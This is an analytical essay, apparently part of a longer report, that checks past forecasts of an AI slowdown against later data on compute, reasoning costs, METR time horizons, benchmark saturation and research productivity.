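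The sceptics were right on the original measure. Codesota (2026), an unofficial tracker, listed a record accuracy of 91.0% in April 2026, or a 9% error rate. But limits on computing power were only part of the reason. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects or carry the wrong label, and experts who reviewed leading models' recorded mistakes judged nearly half to be correct answers. On revised labels that correct for this, the best models have reached more than 95% accuracy at a cost of less than $100 billion.

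The translation target had a similar flaw. Thompson and colleagues defined error as 100 minus a score for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. They estimated that cutting this error from 54% to 30% would cost $10^15. A good human translator would probably miss the 30% target too, because a sentence has many good translations.

### A trend that would have cost the whole economy

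In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked how long that could go on. They used the price of renting Google's AI chips, about $450 for a petaFLOPS-day (a day's work for a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second). At that price OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would have cost at least $1.65 million to train. The trend implied a run costing over $450 million by the end of 2021, and then this:

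| One training run would cost as much as | Date on the trend |
|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| Finding the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy ($450 billion) | October 2024 |
| The entire US economy for a year | June 2026 |

Cheaper chips would delay the last date only slightly, to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

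The supply of chips implied an even earlier limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year and lasted three years. By December 2025, a single training run that kept to the trend would need all of them continuously for three years. They thought their count was probably too high, but a tenfold error would shift the date by only a year. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken already, since GPT-3 and the biggest models after it had fallen below the trend.

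Training compute has grown more slowly than the trend of doubling every 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* reported that it had doubled every six months since the start of the deep-learning era, or quadrupled every year. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, is equivalent to about 240,000 petaFLOPS-days, while the 3.4-month trend would have reached about 20 million by then.

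Lohn and Musser were right that training compute would not keep growing as fast as it had. They inferred that AI progress would come to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on simply using more compute. But developers kept increasing training compute about fivefold a year, or 625-fold over four years. The older trend would have produced a nearly 18,000-fold increase, but the slower growth was still enough for several new generations of models.

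Their forecast depended heavily on the growth rate. If we use their method but let the cost of the most ambitious model for which they had figures in 2021, $19 million, grow fivefold a year instead of more than elevenfold, a training run doesn't cost as much as the US economy produces in a year until 2030. The slower growth delays that date by four years, while halving the price of compute every four years delayed it by five months.

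Lohn and Musser also wrote that the main obstacle to larger models was arguably managing the traffic between thousands of chips. Some experts they cited doubted that anyone could spread such models over many more processors than the 4,480 in one 2021 system. Developers now train models on clusters of more than 100,000 processors.

### Scarcity and slowdown scored separately

| Forecast | Did the input become scarce? | Did capability slow? |
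|---|---|---|
| High-quality text used up by about 2024 | Yes, as originally defined | No |
| All public human text used up between 2026 and 2032 | On the projected path in 2025 | Not so far |
| Lower error rates too expensive to reach | Nobody paid the projected price | On ImageNet's original labels, yes |
| Growth in compute to fall below the 3.4-month trend by about 2024 | Yes, it fell well below it | No |

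The last column uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure general capability. The best models' scores on that index kept rising at a steady rate after the date when high-quality text was forecast to run out.

People who cited these forecasts usually meant that progress would visibly slow, and on the broad measures it didn't. AI would very likely have improved even faster with unlimited text and chips, but a shortage can hold progress back without making it slower than it was before.

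### Spending, power and waiting times

Reinforcement learning and synthetic data largely replace human text with computing power, so developers who avoided a shortage of text now depend more heavily on chips, electricity and money. Forecasts that these will run short are harder to dismiss than forecasts that data will.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). That is about 2.3% of US economic output, slightly more than the 2.2% that Lohn and Musser gave for the Apollo programme. The money pays for thousands of buildings and many uses besides training, and no developer has disclosed a training run that cost close to the $13 billion spent on the Higgs search. But the exhaustion formula applies to spending too. If this spending kept growing by 77% a year while the economy grew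 by 5%, it would reach 10% of US output in about three years. Investors might accept that, but they seem unlikely to accept another three years of growth at the same rate.

Chip supply has grown quickly, but the shortage continues. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sold $89 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to July 2026, and Fortune reported that its total revenue had doubled in a year. Buyers still compete for its best products.

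Power may be the tighter constraint. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined limits on power, chips, data and the speed of moving data between chips. It concluded that developers could probably carry out a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest limits. It also projected single sites of one to five gigawatts by then. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. The largest site had therefore almost reached the bottom of the projected range more than three years before 2030. Some builders have avoided the wait for a grid connection by installing their own gas turbines.

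In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Edelman and Ho (2025) argued for Epoch AI that the time needed to fund and build larger clusters will slow the growth of compute. A developer can rent a small cluster within weeks, but a large one needs a new building, and a very large one needs new power supplies as well. Investors also like to see what the last cluster achieved before they pay for one ten times bigger. Compute grows tenfold a year if each tenfold increase takes one year, but only 3.2-fold if it takes two years and 2.2-fold if it takes three. Growth can slow in this way without any input running out, and more money helps only if it makes construction faster or investors less cautious.

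### What slower compute growth would do

The model by Whitfill and colleagues, which ties the growth of time horizons to that of compute, gives an idea of how much a slowdown in compute growth would matter. In the model, developers use compute both to train the final system and to run experiments that lead to better methods. By comparing models of different sizes from the same families, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training compute, with methods unchanged, makes the time horizon 2.8 times longer. They also estimated that better methods had the same effect as a further 3.5-fold increase in compute each year.

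If actual compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 14-fold and the time horizon grows 3.3-fold, which matches the seven-month doubling time seen until 2025. If compute grows more slowly, developers can run fewer experiments, so their methods improve more slowly.

Under OpenAI's own spending projections, its compute stays near the old trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. This slowdown would delay when AI systems can complete month-long tasks by four years at a 50% success rate and by seven years at an 80% success rate. The delay is longer at 80% because AI systems would reach that milestone later even without a slowdown, so more of the remaining progress would have to happen after 2028.

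These delays depend heavily on details of the model that the data can't settle. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts growth in time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But when Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the returns to compute fall gradually with scale, which fitted their data slightly better, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

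The predicted slowdown isn't due yet, so nobody can test that forecast, but the model's dates already look late. In spring 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach month-long tasks (about 167 hours of work) in early 2028. The model's date without any slowdown was 2029.

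### Paying for longer reasoning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are too expensive to carry progress much further. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models to compare two ways of improving a model's score: training it with more reinforcement learning, or letting it reason for longer before it answers. Matching the gain from 100 times more reasoning typically took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

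Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Ord estimates that a similar improvement would take about 1,000 times more compute for reasoning, or a million times more for reinforcement learning.

How, then, did reinforcement learning produce such large gains in 2024 and 2025? Ord's answer is that developers had been doing very little of it, so they could multiply it many times without much effect on the total bill. Suppose a developer spends 99 units of compute on pre-training and 1 on reinforcement learning:

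| Reinforcement learning | Total | Total compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | |
| 10 | 109 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 199 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,099 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,099 | 9.2 times |

The first two tenfold increases are cheap, but the third multiplies the total bill by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by more than nine. Ord concludes that most further gains from this method will have to come from longer reasoning. Unlike training, which a developer pays for once, reasoning adds a cost every time a customer asks a question.

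In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought larger pre-trained models would still bring some gains and that a lot of new compute was about to arrive. He also pointed out that reinforcement learning helps only with some abilities, mainly those where a program can check the answer.

The date makes this a better forecast than most, but Ord doesn't say which measure of progress should slow. He allows that METR's time horizons might keep rising, because a test that ignores cost may not show how fast costs are rising. A fair test would have to track what AI systems can do at a given price. Without one, Ord's supporters and critics could both claim in 2028 that the same results support them.

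Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, and that there is very little data on how reinforcement learning scales. The second objection seems clearly right, since Ord had to rely on a few published charts from one company.

The first objection is right about existing abilities but less convincing about new ones. Suppose a new ability takes 100 times as much reasoning as customers will pay for, and the cost of a given ability falls tenfold a year. Customers will be able to afford it in two years. But if each year's new ability also takes ten times as much reasoning as the last, the newest one will always cost 100 times what customers will pay, even though each becomes affordable two years later.

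Some recent frontier work has been expensive in this way. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours to produce a proof about the equations of fluid flow, which mathematicians are still reviewing. By an outside estimate, this would cost a customer between several million and about ten million dollars. But even difficult mathematics doesn't always cost this much. The paper also describes a result on the Riemann zeta function, a much-studied object in number theory, for which an Anthropic model wrote about 31 million tokens, about one four-thousandth as many.

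## Claims that AI capability has stopped improving

Forecasters who count tokens and chips can at least say when progress should slow. Since 2022, other critics have repeatedly claimed that AI has stopped improving or is about to, usually after a new model disappointed people. Developers have released enough models since then that most of these claims are now easy to check.

### What the critics claimed

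In March 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of large language models, published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. Deep learning, which all large language models depend on, means training neural networks with many layers. Marcus argued that bigger models had become better at predicting the next word without becoming reliable or understanding what they wrote. He thought developers would have to combine neural networks with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. He also warned that scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding. He did not give a date or name a score that future models would fail to reach.

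More claims of a slowdown followed in November 2024. *The Information* reported that Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model, had fallen short of the company's hopes, and Reuters and Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at other leading developers, including Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start a rival company, said that the gains from bigger pre-trained models had plateaued. Marcus told TIME that AI had finally "hit a wall" and said, "Now it seems like we are stuck." Anthropic replied that it had seen no deviation from the scaling laws, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman posted that "there is no wall".

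Few of these people were neutral. Investors in Anthropic and OpenAI stood to profit from continued progress. Sutskever's company had less computing power than its rivals and would benefit if scale mattered less.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The question was whether one method would reach a very distant goal, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect ten more years of rapid progress. Some commentators nevertheless took the result as expert support for claims of a plateau.

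OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many users thought it was barely better than the models they already had. The computer scientist Cal Newport asked in the *New Yorker*, "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" Early measured gains also looked modest. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, noted that GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate. The previous best model, xAI's Grok 4, had a time horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes.

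The most recent claim comes from AI100, a Stanford University project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel concluded in November 2026 that scaling was running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the most advanced models cost too much. It expected smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to drive the next phase. This forecast, much like Sutskever's, is about methods, and the panel did not claim that AI had stopped improving. It also warned readers that its report would be out of date by the time they read it.

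### What the models did over the same years

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons both cover the whole period after GPT-4. The table's index scores come from Epoch AI, and its first three time horizons come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last horizon comes from METR's 20 November 2026 update, as reported by Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

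| Model | Released | Epoch Capabilities Index | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | About a working week |

Both the index and the time horizon rose faster after people claimed in November 2024 that AI had hit a wall. Scores on the index rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, 12 a year between o1 and GPT-5, and 16 a year between GPT-5 and Astra. OpenAI calculates its own version of the index, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. The time horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and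 o1, and has doubled in under four months since then. METR's new figure for the doubling time is 3.6 months.

METR's estimates of the longest time horizons are very uncertain. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. To locate that point, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR called any value above 16 hours unreliable.

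The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks, but most of its figures for how long they take humans are estimates, because few people will spend a week on a test. The measured pace also depends on which tasks are included. When METR (2026) revised its set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. The exact pace is therefore in doubt, but Astra's lead over GPT-4 is far too large to be a measurement error.

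Scores on tests of mathematics and puzzle-solving rose even more steeply. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, though Epoch AI corrected the set between those dates. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that players must work out without instructions. The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with OpenAI's own software for managing the model's memory, so these scores depend partly on the software around a model.

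Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that test scores and indexes can't settle whether AI progress is accelerating or stalling, because their units aren't constant in size. A step from 126 to 127 on an index needn't represent the same gain in ability as a step from 166 to 167. Test scores can rank two models, he thinks, but can't show how much better one is.

This is a serious problem for claims that progress has sped up or slowed by some percentage, including claims that rely on the rates above. But a ranking is enough to test a claim that progress has stopped. The models of 2026 beat those of 2024 on almost every test that still has room for higher scores, which would not be the case if nothing had improved since November 2024.

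| Claim | Date | Measure named | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus: scale alone won't make AI reliable or give it understanding | March 2022 | None | Models improved enormously, but reliability is still a weakness |
| Press reports: new models gave less than developers had hoped | November 2024 | Developers' private expectations | Probably true |
| Sutskever: gains from bigger pre-trained models have plateaued | November 2024 | None | Partly true, since the gains disappointed but did not vanish |
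| Marcus: "we are stuck" | November 2024 | None | False within about a month |
| AAAI survey: scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI | March 2025 | Arrival of AGI, with no date | Open |
| Critics of GPT-5: AI may not get much better | August 2025 | Impressions of one model | False |
| AI100 panel: scaling is reaching its limits | November 2026 | None | Too early to judge |

Part of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from comparing it with other recent models rather than with GPT-4. GPT-4 arrived 33 months after GPT-3, with nothing nearly as good in between, so the jump was easy to notice. By August 2025, developers were releasing a new leading model every month or two. GPT-5's time horizon was only 25% longer than that of Grok 4, released the month before, but about 45 times longer than GPT-4's.

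In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted that time horizons had not reached eight hours, which he had thought possible by then if developers scaled up reinforcement learning very quickly. But he calculated that horizons had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, without very large jumps. GPT-5 was therefore good evidence against the boldest forecasts, but critics treated it as evidence against progress in general.

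### What the 2024 reports got right

The November 2024 reports about Orion were right. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The launch announcement compared it with GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9% | 37% | 87% |
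| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 31% | 38% | 61% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all three tests, so a bigger pre-training run still helped. But the small reasoning model beat both by a wide margin on mathematics and software. OpenAI charged 30 times as much for input to GPT-4.5 as for input to GPT-4o, and stopped offering GPT-4.5 to software developers that July.

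This doesn't prove that the scaling laws failed. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at about ten times GPT-4's. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, a tenfold increase cuts the loss by 11%. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told TIME that compute had grown about a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With the same exponent, that would cut the loss by 21%. Anyone who expected GPT-4.5 to improve on GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 was expecting about twice what the law predicts.

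Sevilla had talked to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought extremely high expectations might explain the reports. Some had expected a model that could already write a PhD thesis. He said another hundredfold scale-up would need up to a million AI chips, more than any known cluster contained.

By then developers could also improve models through reinforcement learning on checkable problems, as OpenAI had done for o1. Because this training rewards right answers, a model learns to break a problem into steps, notice mistakes and try other approaches. OpenAI could apply it to an existing model without first building a bigger one. Insiders reportedly called an early version of o1 "GPT-4o with reasoning".

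For example, this suddenly raised scores on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Models that only predicted text had improved from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, about a month after Marcus said that AI seemed stuck, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%.

Critics could have anticipated some of this. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 that September, and Sevilla pointed to it as a way for companies to keep improving models while they built larger clusters. The preview beat GPT-4o on some tests and lost on others, so it was reasonable to doubt how far the method would go. But a forecaster who knew about it and still predicted a general slowdown needed some grounds for thinking that reasoning would fail too. Sutskever gave none, and his talk the following month showed that he expected new methods to replace the old one.

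### Reliability and understanding

Marcus still stands by his 2022 essay. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, his May 2026 reply to excitement about METR's chart, he says the essay was about "the limits of pure scaling". Read that way, it has aged fairly well, since developers did find that bigger pre-training runs were no longer enough. But the essay's title was about deep learning, and reinforcement learning is also deep learning, so a reader who took the title literally in 2022 would have been badly unprepared for 2026.

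He also credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as programs that run a model's code or verify its work, and thinks this vindicates his view that AI needs both kinds of software. He has a point about coding agents, which constantly run programs to test their code. The argument works less well for mathematics, where the first reasoning models made large gains by writing out longer chains of reasoning, without running any code.

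Marcus's strongest point in 2026 is about reliability. A time horizon at 50% success describes a system that fails half the time, and few employers would keep a worker like that. For a rough idea of how much the success rate matters, suppose that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Then:

horizon at success rate s = horizon at 50% × ln(s)/ln(0.5)

The multiplier applied to a model's 50% horizon is 0.32 for an 80% success rate and 0.0145 for 99%. A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about five hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%.

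A real model's time horizon at 80% success can be shorter than the formula predicts. For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula gives 93 minutes, but according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (2025), the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

METR's 80% time horizon barely rose in late 2025, which would have looked like a plateau to anyone watching only that measure. It was 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August and 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November, even though Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was twice GPT-5's. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of GPT-5 had correctly doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's 80% horizon that year. In early 2026, however, METR's chart puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours at 80% success, roughly nine times Opus 4.5's figure.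 METR had changed its tasks in January, which may account for some of the increase, but hardly all of it.

Marcus's other complaint, that models don't understand what they write, is harder to score because people disagree about what would count as understanding. He suggests asking a model to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. ARC-AGI-3 was designed to test a related ability, discovering the rules of an unfamiliar game. The rise in scores from 0.5% to 62.7% suggests that models have become much better at this. It doesn't settle whether they understand anything in Marcus's sense, and a critic could reasonably ask for tests closer to ordinary life.

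### Why a test with little room left looks like a slowdown

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reports that yearly gains on MMLU, the older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Over the same years, annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi interprets this as diminishing returns on research effort. The smaller gains can mislead, however, because scores on any test, including MMLU-Pro, flatten near 100% even if models keep improving.

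The falling gains are what we would see even if progress had been perfectly steady. Suppose that a model starts at GPT-3's score of 44% in 2020, and that its ratio of right answers to wrong ones doubles every year:

| Year | Right answers for each wrong one | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.8 | 44.0% | |
| 2021 | 1.6 | 61.1% | 17.1 |
| 2022 | 3.1 | 75.9% | 14.8 |
| 2023 | 6.3 | 86.3% | 10.4 |
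| 2024 | 12.6 | 92.6% | 6.4 |
| 2025 | 25.1 | 96.2% | 3.5 |

The first and last gains are almost the same as El Louadi's, but in this example only the score slows down. By the end, four points are left to gain, so even a perfect model would appear to have stalled. Real models have less room than that because some benchmark questions are faulty. Researchers who checked a sample of MMLU's questions in 2024 estimated that about 6% contained errors, such as a wrong answer in the key.

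El Louadi could answer that he was comparing gains with spending, which grew almost fivefold. The return per dollar may well have fallen, as we would expect from the scaling laws, but MMLU scores were too close to the maximum to measure how far. He was mainly arguing against the idea that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and he describes progress up to 2025 as rapid and smooth. Readers who cite his MMLU figures as proof of a plateau are claiming more than he did.

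The same thing is about to happen to FrontierMath Tier 4. The best score rose by more than 90 points between July 2025 and September 2026, and it can now rise by at most 2.4. Yearly gains on the benchmark will therefore fall sharply in 2027, even if AI keeps improving at mathematics.

Researchers usually respond by writing a harder test, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this leaves no long trend line to extend. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons are two attempts to combine results from many tests into one series.

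Even a joined series needs harder questions as models improve. METR (2026) described its expanded set of tasks as "now nearly saturated". Saturation makes the error range of the measured horizon very wide, but it doesn't flatten the horizon as it would a percentage score.

METR's own staff can therefore find it hard to score a forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January prediction that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. When METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February, she concluded that her forecast was much too low, though she did not take the exact number literally. The working-week time horizon in METR's November update is close to her 40-hour figure, but it comes from a different set of tasks.

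### Benchmarks and work inside the companies

The best current objection to all of these series comes from the writer and investor Ramez Naam. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), he accepts that AI is impressive and improving, but argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how long a task AI can complete in real work and how fast that length is growing.

Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks their researchers gave to AI agents. At 80% success, he found a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes a generous adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and broken tools.

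He compared these with what the benchmarks imply. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon has roughly doubled with every five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a forecaster can estimate a new model's horizon from its index score. These estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's real figure and 41 times longer than Google's. *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario describing a very fast rise in AI capability, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

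OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the success rates for longer tasks in March and October, which are in the first two rows of the table below. The other two rows are rough estimates from curves of the kind METR uses. Each curve passes through one month's two success rates, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
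|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the implied horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, but at 80% it hardly changed. The 80% estimates are weaker because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data, but they agree with Naam, who also found slow growth at 80% between June and October. If this pattern is real, OpenAI's agents are finishing many more of the long jobs they used to fail while still failing a persistent share of the short ones, which is the kind of problem Marcus describes.

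A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would be about 20 months behind the benchmarks. Naam agrees that exponential growth can close even a hundredfold gap in seven doublings. His case therefore depends more on the slow growth at 80% than on the size of the gap, and he has only a few months of data on that growth, from one company.

Some of the gap also comes from how people count the hours. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but an expert who knows the particular field can be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applies to OpenAI's researchers, a factor of only three or four is left to explain, which is less than eight months of progress at the benchmark's pace. Naam knows about this difference and considers the remaining gap too large to dismiss.

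OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents as the models improved. This could bias the trend in either direction. If researchers learn which tasks the agents do well, success rates rise faster than ability. But they may also start handing over harder tasks that take a person the same number of hours, which would hide real improvement.

Other evidence from inside a company points towards faster progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But this is another benchmark result, so it doesn't resolve doubts about benchmarks themselves.

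METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, which usually involves other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Code that passes every automatic test may still be code that colleagues wouldn't want to maintain. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that few of the tasks carry severe penalties for mistakes or require the model to use a limited resource well.

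In *The latest AI scaling graph* (May 2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis dismissed a popular prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest intellectual tasks that take longer than an hour. On OpenAI's data, they were right. As late as March 2026, the company's agents succeeded at fewer than a quarter of research tasks that take two to four hours, and many of those tasks were probably less messy than the ones in the prediction.

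By October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that people have to fix.

METR has begun to measure open-ended work directly. In July 2026 it tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1% of speed took an estimated $2,500 in labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that, with budgets of up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about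 1% and 1.5%. The best agents could compete with people on small budgets, but above about $3,300 people achieved more for the same money.

For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, and to score philosophical arguments. The models scored the arguments worse than people did, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

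METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it can't yet estimate how fast models are improving at them. Faisal reports that in November its staff rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, though they still had no use for the ones it designed. A year earlier they had rated every model "clearly below the bar".

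## When each advance takes more research

METR asked those models to try designing tests of AI, which is part of AI research. If AI systems learn to do the rest of that research, they could undermine the rising-effort argument that progress slows unless people keep putting more work into each advance. Companies usually supply the extra work by hiring, but an AI system that could do research would supply some of it as it improved.

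### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known evidence that effort rises comes from four economists, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If 100 researchers improve a product by 5% a year, and a decade later the same 5% takes 200 researchers, research productivity has halved, but customers notice no slowdown.

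For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues took the growth rate from Moore's law, a doubling of density about every two years. To count researchers, they divided what chip-makers and their equipment suppliers spent on research by the average wage of highly skilled workers. This gives a number of "effective" researchers, in which money spent on laboratories counts as if it had hired people. They found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

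Returns to research fell by almost 7% a year for four decades, but chip density kept growing at a steady rate because companies kept paying for more researchers. A sceptic who predicted the falling returns in 1971 would have been right, but if they had also predicted that chips would soon improve more slowly, they would have been wrong for about forty years.

Farming shows the same pattern. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, at a fairly steady rate. Research on better corn and soybean seed grew more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009. (A broader count, which includes research on pesticides and weedkillers, grew more slowly.)

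In medicine, the results are less regular. Research effort on new drugs grew about ninefold between 1970 and 2015, while the number of newly approved drugs per unit of effort fell to about a fifth of its 1970 level. That number had fallen to an eleventh by 2007 before partly recovering. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. Each trial was associated with more than eight years saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but little more than one in 2006. The figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s.

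There are good reasons to doubt the exact size of these declines. Chip-makers' research budgets also paid for lower power use and new kinds of chip, so measuring progress by density alone leaves out part of what the money bought. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work. If useful effort grows only as the number of researchers to the power 0.75, 18 times as many researchers provide about 9 times as much effort, which halves the measured decline.

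Another objection is that the case studies follow existing products. Researchers can move from a product that has become hard to improve to a new one where progress is easier, and a study of the old product would miss this. Bloom and colleagues answered by looking at whole firms, whose products change over time, and found a steep decline there too.

The most basic dispute is whether to measure progress in percentages. An engineer who helped double a chip's density in 2014 added far more transistors than one who did so in 1971, so research productivity rose enormously if we count transistors. Bloom and colleagues used percentages because some theories of economic growth predict that a constant number of researchers will produce constant percentage growth, a prediction their data contradict. Forecasts about chips and AI also usually concern percentage growth or doubling times, so percentages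 are the more useful measure here.

### When the technology does its own research

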